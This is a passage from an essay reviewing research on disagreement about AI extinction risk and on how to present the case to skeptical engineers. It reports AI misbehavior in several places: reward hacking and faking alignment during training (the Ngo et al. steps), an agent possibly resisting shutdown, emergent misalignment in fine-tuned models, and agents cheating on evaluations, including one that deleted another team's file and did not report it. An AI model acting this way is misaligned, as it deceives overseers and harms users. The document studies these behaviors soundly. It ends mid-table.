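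Different expectations about the speed of progress therefore explain part of the disagreement. A newer survey by the Institute gives a rough idea of how much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly, which is a factor of 5.4 in the odds. In the 2023 project, the groups' odds that AI would kill most of humanity differed by a factor of about 47. So even if every skeptic had expected slow progress and every worried participant had expected rapid progress, a factor of nearly nine would remain. (The comparison is crude, because the two surveys asked different people about catastrophes of different sizes.)

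Some of the disagreement was about definitions. The 2023 project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a nearly total and permanent collapse, so a permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive wouldn't count. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who otherwise had similar estimates to the worried group, thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Two people could therefore expect the same future and still give very different answers if only one had read the definition carefully.

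*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The distinction is useful because a clear explanation can quickly resolve confusion about definitions but can't settle how fast AI will progress.

### The skeptics' own case

The skeptics in the 2023 project had several reasons for their low estimates, and most of them don't depend on a misunderstanding:

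- Killing everyone is very hard. People live in remote places, and even an AI that killed billions could leave survivors who rebuild.
- An AI with strange goals might have no reason to wipe people out. Blake pointed out that humans have never tried to exterminate cockroaches, however much they dislike having them in the kitchen.
- Deception and violence are costly. They use up resources and risk retaliation, so systems that avoid them may perform better.
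- People will respond. Skeptics expected early accidents to lead to better safeguards, and some thought other AI systems would help to stop a dangerous one.
- Adoption takes time. Self-driving cars showed how long the last few difficult situations can take, and the physical world may be harder for AI than office work.

These arguments have weaknesses too. The cockroach comparison works only if people would be as little in an AI's way as cockroaches are in ours, and humans have driven many other species extinct without trying to. Some skeptics also argued that human extinction would help with only a small share of possible goals. This fails for the same reason as the counting argument for misalignment, because counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training tends to produce.

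The best-known recent version of the skeptical case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organizations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think safety depends heavily on defenses outside the AI system. A model asked to write a persuasive email may lack the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can still catch the fraud.

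An engineer can hold this view without thinking AI is harmless. In the Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. Some of the forecasters expected warning events like these to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. To change their minds, a speaker would have to explain why the warnings might not come or why people might ignore them, rather than describe a misaligned AI again.

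### Predictions that have already failed

Skeptics have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks.

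The experts on the Institute's newer panel expected more, but at least one milestone they forecast still came early. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. About a year later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

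Given these results, the objection that AI can't do original intellectual work is out of date. At least in mathematics, it's also hard to argue that learning from text would bring only limited gains, as two skeptics did in 2023 interviews. The objections about robots, slow adoption and human responses are still open.

Skeptics have noticed the progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), between summer 2025 and spring 2026 superforecasters raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology as important as credit cards and 8 is one as important as electricity. Experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06.

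But higher expectations of AI don't necessarily mean more fear of it. One development the 2023 participants considered was AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030. Their answers implied that learning whether it could would leave a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant slightly further apart. Among the 2022 forecasters, accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone's confidence about the pace of AI, but they don't show which side is right about extinction.

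### Who has to prove what

Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed most deeply about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried participants thought it was the claim that humans would stay safe alongside something much smarter.

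A worried participant described how this affects the arithmetic. Skeptics list the things that have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiply their probabilities. The worried group lists the things that have to go right. With invented numbers, five steps toward disaster that each have a 25% chance give

$$0.25^5 \approx 0.1\%,$$

while four conditions for survival that each have a 93% chance give

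$$1 - 0.93^4 \approx 25\%.$$

These are almost exactly the two groups' starting medians. None of the inputs looks extreme, and someone could find either list reasonable if they saw only that one. Both calculations assume that each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. If one failure makes the next more likely, using 25% for all five steps gives a result that is far too low.

A speaker could explain this difference in a few minutes, and doing so might be more useful than offering another thought experiment. But understanding the difference doesn't tell the engineer which list to use. Skeptics distrusted long chains of theory in general. As Blake put it, "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory."

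### Who is speaking

People also disagree about whose judgment counts. The 2023 participants considered what they would think if, by 2030, at least three of five well-known alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. The median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Skeptics would learn most from whether other superforecasters had changed their minds.

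Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this is simple deference. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen good evidence. Still, the same explanation could have more effect coming from a respected colleague than from a professional advocate. The machine learning researchers who rated introductions to AI safety in 2022 also preferred pieces by their colleagues, though this may have been because of the content rather than who wrote it.

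### Careers and identity

Another explanation is that AI researchers have a motive to reject the case for AI risk, since it threatens their work and their self-image. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, has done the best-known research on this kind of bias. In 2012, he and his colleagues reported on a survey of 1,540 American adults. Those who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided along cultural lines about climate change, and were no more worried about it overall.

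In a later experiment, Kahan and colleagues showed people a table of results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually read it correctly. When the same numbers were about gun control, they did much better if the correct answer suited their politics. This suggested that skilled people use their skill to defend their side, but the result has not held up well. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans.

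For AI, the 2023 project provides some evidence against self-interest as the main cause of skepticism. Superforecasters don't build AI for a living, yet they gave far lower estimates than the tournament's AI experts. Many people who do build it are worried, including those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Self-interest may still affect some researchers' views.

Identity could also affect both sides. One tournament participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement is consistent with people seeking evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. Their specific evidence is about the people most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was. A speaker who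 makes the same mistake could easily misjudge how much of the case an engineer already accepts.

### Whether the subject is a distraction

Some researchers object to talk of extinction because they think it takes attention away from harms AI already causes, such as fraud and discrimination. This is a claim about priorities, which someone can make however likely they think extinction is. In the University College London survey, about three times as many researchers mentioned malicious use as mentioned existential risk. Similarly, the skeptics in the 2023 project gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, compared with 2% in the worried group.

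Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with 10,800 people and found that reading about existential risk from AI didn't make them less concerned about its immediate harms. This suggests that the subject doesn't distract the public, but it doesn't show where research money or lawmakers' time goes. An engineer who objects that existential risk is a distraction needs evidence about that, and a better argument that AI could kill everyone might only strengthen the objection.

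### Telling the two kinds of skeptic apart

A skeptic who understands the case for AI risk should be able to state it well enough to satisfy someone who believes it. Researchers could test this by asking skeptical engineers and worried researchers to each write the strongest case they can. Other worried researchers would then read the texts in pairs, one from each group, and guess which one a believer wrote. If the skeptics understand the case, the guesses should be right about half the time. With 100 independent guesses, the test would have about an 86% chance of detecting a true success rate of 65%.

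The test should ask for the reasoning behind each step, since anyone can memorize a list of headings. Failing it doesn't show that misunderstanding caused the skepticism, so researchers would then give a full explanation to a random half of the skeptics who failed and compare the two halves' estimates of the risk a few weeks later. If the half that received the explanation can now pass but is no more worried than the other half, the original misunderstanding wasn't what made them skeptical. If that half gives higher estimates, at least part of their skepticism came from never having had a good explanation, though they may have heard a bad one or none at all.

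The Institute could run a small version of the first part now. It already has the 2023 participants' summaries of both sides and only needs worried researchers who haven't read them.

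## Does it help to state objections and answer them?

Some skeptics of AI risk may believe something false, such as that no AI system can act without a person approving each step. A speaker could explain how AI agents work without mentioning the false belief, or could state the belief, say that it is wrong and explain why. Researchers have compared these two approaches in dozens of experiments, and stating and correcting the belief usually works somewhat better. But nearly all of the experiments used questions with known answers, and many objections to AI risk concern unsettled questions.

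### How a refutation text works

Researchers call a text of the second kind a refutation text. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives a short example: many people believe that the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, but this is not true, because the government removed the last subspecies from it in 1999.

One common explanation of why this helps assumes that people can't delete what they have learned. Someone who reads an ordinary article about falcons may learn that the birds have recovered and still believe they are on the endangered species list, because nothing prompted them to compare the two ideas. A refutation text brings both ideas to mind at once. The reader can then notice that they conflict, and the text's explanation gives them something to believe instead. The old idea stays in memory but now competes with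 the correct one.

In *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, Mason and Geller tested how much the refutation itself adds. They gave 95 undergraduates texts about common misconceptions on six science topics. Each text had two nearly identical versions, one of which left out the statement that named and rejected the misconception.

| Students who endorsed the misconception | Before reading | Right after | Two weeks later |
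|---|---|---|---|
| Text with the refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Text without it | 66% | 40% | 45% |

The explanation accounted for much of the drop in endorsement. Without the refutation, endorsement was 21 points lower after two weeks than at the start. Adding the refutation, which was only a few words long, increased the drop to 32 points.

Students who found a text more surprising were also more likely to drop the misconception right away, with the odds nearly tripling for each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise. Confusion made no clear difference. The surprise result fits the idea that readers have to notice a conflict, although Mason and Geller only measured surprise and didn't try to cause it. If surprise does matter, a refutation should have less effect on an engineer who has heard it before.

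### How much it helps

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons covering 3,869 participants. On average, people who read a refutation text scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a later test than people who learned the same material another way. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of the other group, compared with 50% if refutation had no effect.

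The true effect may be smaller. The average effect was 0.11 in comparisons from dissertations and 0.45 in those from journal articles, possibly because disappointing results often stay out of journals. When Schroeder and Kucera used a statistical method to fill in studies that seemed to be missing, the overall effect fell to 0.28, or 61% instead of 66%. Their other checks found little sign that studies were missing.

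Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in a larger meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*. They registered their plan in advance and covered 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, with 10,265 participants. Compared with other texts, refutation texts increased belief in the correct account by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced belief in the misconception by about the same amount.

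Danielson and colleagues also examined 26 features that might make refutation more or less effective, including the readers' level of education, the length of the text and whether the topic was controversial. None made a significant difference, and they don't explain why the results varied so much between studies. The researchers estimate that the effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26. A negative effect would mean that the ordinary text worked better, but not necessarily that the refutation backfired, because both texts could still leave readers better informed than no text at all.

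The range of topics is narrow too. A 2021 critical review by Zengilowski and colleagues, discussed by Danielson and colleagues, found that Newtonian physics, genetically modified food, evolution, energy, the seasons and vaccines accounted for nearly half of the articles. Most studies also used only one topic, so a good result might have come from one well-written text. Mason and Geller used six topics partly for this reason, and the advantage of refutation didn't differ significantly across the six.

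None of this research shows how refutation texts affect people who know a subject well. Of Schroeder and Kucera's 44 comparisons, 37 didn't report how much participants already knew, six involved people with little knowledge, and one involved people with mixed levels of knowledge. Extra teaching help can make knowledgeable people learn less. Schroeder and Kucera had hoped to check whether refutation texts have this effect, but the studies didn't report enough to tell.

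Being confident in a mistake is different from being knowledgeable, and it seems to be less of an obstacle to correction than one might expect. Van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues (2015), in *Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions*, found that refutations were especially good at correcting errors people held with high confidence. An engineer who is confident in a mistake may therefore be easier to correct than one who is hesitant about it.

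### Teachers who changed their minds for a month

The best evidence on working professionals comes from a study of Spanish schoolteachers. In *The effectiveness of refutation texts to correct misconceptions among educators*, Ferrero, Hardwicke and colleagues (2020) asked teachers how strongly they believed myths about learning, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Each teacher later read short refutations of six myths but not of three others, which were included for comparison.

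In the first experiment, with 45 teachers, belief in the refuted myths fell more than belief in the myths that weren't refuted. The strongest beliefs fell most, though they also had the most room to fall. Years of teaching experience made no clear difference. Some refutations also explained that the myth came from an unreliable source, but this had no detectable additional effect.

A second experiment tested 35 teachers and retested them 30 days later. By then, their belief in the refuted myths had returned almost to where it started, and refuting a myth no longer had a significant advantage over leaving it unchallenged. The teachers were also slightly more willing to use classroom methods based on the refuted myths than those based on the unchallenged ones, which Ferrero and colleagues call a small backfire effect. This effect was unexpected and the sample was small, so someone should repeat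 the experiment before anyone relies on it. But it illustrates that correcting a belief may not change what people plan to do.

Danielson and colleagues describe a similar loss in a study of professionals who work with autistic people, including speech pathologists and behavior analysts. A refutation corrected myths about autism at first, but the effect faded, even among those who knew a lot about autism.

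Studies of students are more encouraging. Schroeder and Kucera found about the same advantage on tests given the same day (0.39) as on tests given eight days to a month later (0.43). Only two comparisons used a longer delay. However, *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* reports that readers could apply a corrected belief to a new text soon after reading the refutation but not after a longer gap. Engineers would have to apply a correction in a similar way if they learned in March why an objection fails and met a different version of it in June.

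Nobody knows whether the teachers forgot more because they were professionals. Their jobs may have kept exposing them to the same myths, whereas a student who reads about falcons may not think about them again for weeks. An engineer whose colleagues all regard AI as an ordinary tool likewise keeps hearing that view, so one good explanation may not be enough.

### Whether corrections backfire

Some speakers avoid mentioning objections because they have heard that correcting people makes them cling to their beliefs. *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the most famous evidence for this, an experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Participants read a mock news article containing a real quotation in which President Bush implied that Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some versions added a correction from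 an official report, which had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who didn't read it.

This result has proved hard to reproduce. Nyhan and Reifler obtained it in 2005, but in their 2006 follow-up the correction moved conservatives' belief toward the correct view, according to *Processing political misinformation*. That paper found no backfire in two further experiments. Wood and Porter looked for the effect on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016). They told Poynter (2016) that they found no consistent evidence of it and that people of all political views generally moved at least part of the way toward the facts. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) lists 15 studies that failed to find backfire, including one by Nyhan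 and colleagues.

A related fear is that repeating a myth makes it more familiar and therefore more believable. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found only one clear demonstration of this, in an unpublished manuscript about a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. A later study reported that correcting vaccine myths had backfired, but *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated the study and did not reproduce that result.

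Corrections may still do less good than people hope. A recent meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín found that correcting false claims about science had an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.04 to 0.26. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. But even on Chan and Albarracín's estimate, any average backfire effect would probably be small. The better-supported problem is that corrections are incomplete. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* cites considerable evidence that people keep using a false claim in their reasoning after someone has corrected it.

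These findings are reassuring about naming an objection in order to answer it, but much less so about toy arguments. The experiments tested factual corrections, often from an authoritative source, and a toy argument doesn't correct anything. Separate evidence also supports the weak evidence effect.

The participants were also mostly members of the public. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, a summary with the same title as Wood and Porter's paper, Flynn and Li suggest that corrections rarely backfire because most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against them. Engineers might enjoy that effort, so corrections might backfire more often with them.

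### Objections with and without answers

Persuasion researchers have studied a closely related question by comparing two-sided messages, which mention opposing arguments, with one-sided messages, which don't. Meta-analyses by Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999 both found that mentioning objections tends to make a message more persuasive if the message answers them and less persuasive if it doesn't.

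Danielson and colleagues have some newer evidence. In 16 of their studies, the comparison text presented both sides without refuting either. On tests after reading, readers of refutation texts scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than readers of these two-sided texts, and 0.39 higher than readers of one-sided texts. We would expect a larger advantage over two-sided texts if unanswered objections do harm, but the difference between the two figures could easily be chance. In studies that measured each reader's change in belief, the advantage was smaller over two-sided texts (0.34) than over one-sided texts (0.44).

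Whether to mention an objection should also depend on how many listeners already have it. Suppose an explanation of AI risk would leave an engineer with no objections at an estimate of 10%. The objection that AI is only a tool divides the odds by three, which lowers the estimate to 3.6%. A good but incomplete answer brings the odds back to 0.8 times their value without the objection, which raises the estimate to 8.2%. In Field's survey, 37% of experts agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. The last column uses that share, and the other numbers are invented.

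| What the speaker does | Engineers who already have the objection | Engineers who don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the objection out | 3.6% | 10% | 7.6% |
| Mentions it without an answer | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Mentions it and answers it | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

Mentioning the objection without answering it is the worst choice, because it gives every listener a doubt that only some of them had. Answering it is better than leaving it out once about 29% of the audience already has it. If only 10% did, leaving it out would look better at first, with an average of 9.4%. But some of those listeners would later hear the objection without an answer, and McGuire's experiments suggest that hearing it answered first would have protected them.

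The calculation assumes that the speaker has a good answer. If a weak answer raises the estimate only from 3.6% to 5%, stating the objection and answering it is worse than leaving it out, unless more than about three quarters of the audience has already thought of it. A speaker may still have a duty to mention a strong objection that listeners haven't thought of, because leaving it out would keep their estimates higher only by keeping them less informed.

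### What 500 Americans made of the arguments

AI Impacts found the effect of unanswered objections by accident. Grace and Young had listed arguments for AI risk and wanted to know whether the public would also dislike the ones they themselves considered weakest. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the resulting polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate.

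In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Those who became less worried often still called the argument fairly compelling. The estimates seem to have fallen because each argument came with a list of counterarguments and no replies to them. In the main poll of 500 people, which left the counterarguments out, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them.

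Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as the smaller poll's 21 to 7 about 1% of the time, and one as uneven as the main poll's, roughly 100 to 75, about 6% of the time. The evidence that the counterarguments lowered people's estimates is therefore stronger than the evidence that the arguments raised them. But AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the polls could have contributed.

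The drop fits the two meta-analyses of persuasion, and it may have been reasonable. People read an argument and several objections to it, and most of those whose views shifted found the objections more convincing. One reader of the results proposed adding a reply to each objection, which would show whether replies undo the drop. The drop might be smaller among engineers, who would already have thought of many of the objections.

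One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts considers this evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. Some answers were also hard to interpret. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

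People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, than people who answered another way, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Some of the changes in the poll therefore didn't reflect a change of mind.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. AI Impacts found this interesting because people who worry about AI often use the argument in public. As another reader suggested, it probably did badly because it gave 5% as an example of how likely experts think extinction is. Participants started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so the figure gave most of them a reason to worry less. It could give an engineer who starts at 1% a reason to worry more. The result is a reason not to cite a number without knowing what the audience already believes, but it is weak evidence about whether engineers respect expert opinion.

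The ranking of the other arguments is too noisy to be much use. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, ahead of those about dangerous new agents, but if AI Impacts divided the main poll evenly, about 45 people saw each argument. At the overall rates, a typical argument would then raise nine people's estimates and lower seven people's, and chance would often shift that difference by four in either direction. AI Impacts describes the poll as small and scrappy, without careful analysis or error checking.

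### When nobody knows the answer

In a refutation text, the writer tells readers that they are wrong. This is fair when the answer can be looked up, such as whether the peregrine falcon is on a government list, but not when experts disagree and nobody can check yet, as with whether future AI systems will have goals of their own. An engineer who reads "many people think AI is only a tool, but this is false" may know enough to see that the writer has claimed too much.

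There is little evidence on whether refutation texts, which state a misconception and then correct it, change people's opinions. Schroeder and Kucera included only studies that tested factual knowledge and excluded those that measured beliefs or opinions. They say that how people's existing misconceptions affect the results is an open question, and that these misconceptions may matter more for subjects without a clear correct answer. Danielson and colleagues found seven studies that measured attitudes, and refutation texts had no clear effect on them (0.08 standard deviations). An engineer could therefore accept every factual correction in an essay about AI and be no more concerned after reading it.

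A speaker can still use the format by separating the parts of an objection that have a known answer from those that don't. The sample reply below, to the claim that AI is only a tool without goals of its own, uses ordinary type for established statements and italics for contested ones.

> Many people think of AI as a tool without goals of its own, which is a good description of a program that translates a sentence and then stops. Companies also sell AI agents, which take on a task and choose many of the steps themselves. Developers train these agents by reinforcing behavior that scores well, rather than writing the choices by hand, and the agents sometimes learn something the developers didn't intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin, and it learned to go to the place where the coin had always been. *It makes sense to say that this agent had the wrong goal.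 More capable agents will probably pursue goals more consistently, including in situations that nobody tested. Some may then resist being turned off, since they can't finish a task while off.* Researchers disagree about how likely that is, and many expect ordinary safeguards to prevent it.

The reply begins with what is right about the objection, as the answer to Ångström did, and then describes systems that the word "tool" fits less well. It never calls the objection false. It would correct an engineer who thought that every AI system waits for a person to approve each step. One who already knew about agents would learn less, but would at least see which of the speaker's claims rest on weaker evidence.

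The established claims don't imply the contested ones. A skeptic can accept the coin example and still say that the agent learned a habit of running to the same place, without planning anything. Belrose and Pope would probably say something like this. Someone who expects agents to pursue goals more consistently as they improve needs evidence about more capable systems, which better writing can't provide.

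The italics also have a drawback, because they show readers exactly where to object, and the last sentence raises a doubt about safeguards that the reply doesn't answer. Based on Allen's and O'Keefe's findings, this could make the reply less persuasive than a version that sounded certain. But an engineer who noticed that the certain version was overstated might stop trusting the sentences that are true.

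Nobody has tested a reply like this on engineers. Researchers could randomly assign people who agree with the "only a tool" statement to read this version, a version that calls the objection false, or something unrelated. They could then ask for the participants' views that day and a month later. If the effect were as large as the 0.37 that Danielson and colleagues found for factual beliefs, a study with about 115 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

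Engineers can also mean different things by "only a tool". One may mean that AI has no feelings, which the sample doesn't contradict. Another may mean that a person will always be able to turn it off, as about a third of Field's experts believed, and the sample hardly covers that. A speaker who answers the wrong version has raised the engineer's objection without answering it, so it helps to ask the engineer first what they mean.

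## Do technical arguments and experiments persuade better?

People who give advice on reaching engineers often recommend changing the content of the argument, because better wording can't settle whether capable AI systems will pursue goals of their own. A speaker can build the case from the training methods engineers already use, or show them an experiment on a real model. Either is harder to dismiss than a story about paperclips. But nobody has measured whether either approach raises experts' estimates of the risk, and both are strongest on the early steps of the argument, which many experts already accept.

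### Engineers and philosophers

Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* (2022) is the first of the blog posts that the machine learning researchers liked best in 2022. It describes two groups who talk past each other, one taking what Steinhardt calls the engineering approach and the other the philosophy approach. Engineers study existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to grow. Philosophers think about very advanced systems and will reason about a paperclip maximizer even if nothing like it could exist today.

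Engineers and philosophers both think that AI systems with the wrong objectives are a problem, engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommendation system and philosophers because of arguments like Bostrom's. They disagree more about what else matters. When a self-driving car fails in conditions that weren't in its training data, an engineer sees an important safety problem. A philosopher may expect more data to fix it, and worry instead about situations for which people can't supply data even in principle.

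Steinhardt, who started out mostly on the engineering side, says the typical machine learning researcher has about 0% sympathy for the philosophical side. But Steinhardt argues that the engineering approach gives a reason to take thought experiments seriously. Neural networks have repeatedly changed in kind as they have grown. Anyone who extrapolates from that record should expect future systems to fail in ways that no current system does, so studying current systems isn't enough. This argument would probably persuade an engineer more than a thought experiment alone, because it starts from a trend the engineer can check. Steinhardt also thinks philosophers underrate experiments, whose results often generalize surprisingly far.

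In a later post, *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave rough weights to nine ways of predicting what future AI will be like. Out of a total of 10.7, current machine learning got 4, the study of complex systems 3, thought experiments 2, humans 0.3 and other animals 0.1. Humans and other animals together therefore have less than 4% of the weight. These are one person's judgments, and Steinhardt says the right weights depend on the question. Still, they suggest that the argument from smarter animals is one of the weakest openings for this audience.

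### The case rebuilt from training

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, complain that most earlier writing on AI risk relied on abstract concepts from an older kind of AI. They start instead from a network that learns to predict text and then receives rewards based on what people prefer. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rewards contain mistakes. Researchers once used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people giving the rewards.
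2. More capable systems will know more about their own situation, including what their supervisors look for. If developers penalize the misbehavior they catch, they may get better behavior, or they may get misbehavior that is harder to catch.
3. Systems will increasingly plan toward goals, meaning outcomes that they represent internally and consistently favor. Some of these goals will carry over to situations unlike anything in training.
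4. Training favors goals that consistently go together with reward. Some of these are unintended, such as convincing people rather than telling them the truth, or acquiring resources.
5. A system with an ambitious unintended goal has a reason to seek power. It also has a reason to behave well during training, since its developers will then trust it and leave its goal alone.
6. Such systems could gain enough power to threaten humanity.

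This fills several gaps that technical readers found in the toy versions. Step 4 describes how a system could acquire a bad goal, whereas the paperclip story starts with one already in place. Ngo and colleagues also use inductive bias as a premise, which Sabien's picture of many shapes left out. "Follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English", so a preference for simplicity could produce goals broader than the training data.

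They restate Bostrom's point, that understanding people isn't the same as sharing their aims, for a system that learns its predictions and its scoring separately. A machine learning researcher could build such a system and test whether the point holds.

Ngo and colleagues also admit things that toy arguments usually leave out:

- Many of their concepts are still abstract and informal.
- They take no firm position on how far existing networks have internal goals. They only claim that such goals will become much more common.
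- A system might learn good goals along with bad ones, and with luck the good ones would prevent serious harm. (They doubt that this would last, because a system pursuing a bad goal hard enough would find loopholes in the good ones.)
- Fetching one coffee gives a robot only a brief reason to survive, so their argument is about goals with a much longer horizon.
- They can't say how an AI would take power. They offer two sketches, one in which people hand more and more decisions to AI assistants and one in which AI systems design new weapons.

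An engineer can use these admissions to find the weak points. Researchers have documented reward mistakes many times, but the claim about goals in step 3 is largely a prediction, and Belrose and Pope would probably reject the argument at that step. For step 5, Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which safety training often failed to remove bad behavior from large models that had learned to hide it. The researchers had put the behavior there on purpose, so the experiment shows that it can survive safety training but doesn't show that it would arise on its own.

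Step 6 gets the least support. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, tries to supply it without anything an engineer would call science fiction. It rules out advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement and persuasion beyond that of the best human con artist. This leaves the AI with only its speed, memory and planning skill, which the essay concludes are dangerous enough. But the essay assumes that safety research has failed and that someone has given the AI the goal of making Earth uninhabitable, so it skips the steps Ngo and colleagues worked hardest on.

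The essay also quotes a 2019 talk by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who said that many and perhaps most AI researchers who meet summarized versions of these concerns "tend to bounce off them". He thought people should take that seriously. But his remark is an impression from conversations, and it doesn't show whether the same researchers would have bounced off the full version.

### Experiments on real models

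The other recommendation is to show engineers experimental results, such as those on emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

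Models that Betley and colleagues trained in nearly the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, so further training alone wasn't the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code didn't become misaligned either if a user had asked for it, say for a lesson on security, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough. Betley and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the intent the code implied. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

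This is good evidence that training can change a model in ways its developers don't expect, but poor evidence that models plan toward bad goals. A model may recommend enslaving humanity without trying to bring it about. Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and Zhang and colleagues found it inconsistent across test questions.

Measurements of cheating are closer to what an engineer might encounter at work. Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they take a shortcut that satisfies the scorer or do something they shouldn't. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models, each tested on 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had cheated in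 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the high end, with 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in tests of hacking skill, where each task has rules about what is in scope. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat some of the time, though nobody had prompted it to. The rates for five models ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study (茄子, 2026). More capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal.

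These results can reassure people as well as alarm them, because the 0.8% figure suggests that some developers have found ways to make cheating rare. A speaker who quotes only the 62.8% is relying on the engineer not to look up the lower figure.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, which ranged from no warning about cheating to a list of forbidden behaviors and a threat of automatic failure. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied groups of agents that could see each other's work.

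| What differed | Lower rate of cheating | Higher rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The model (Gray Swan) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
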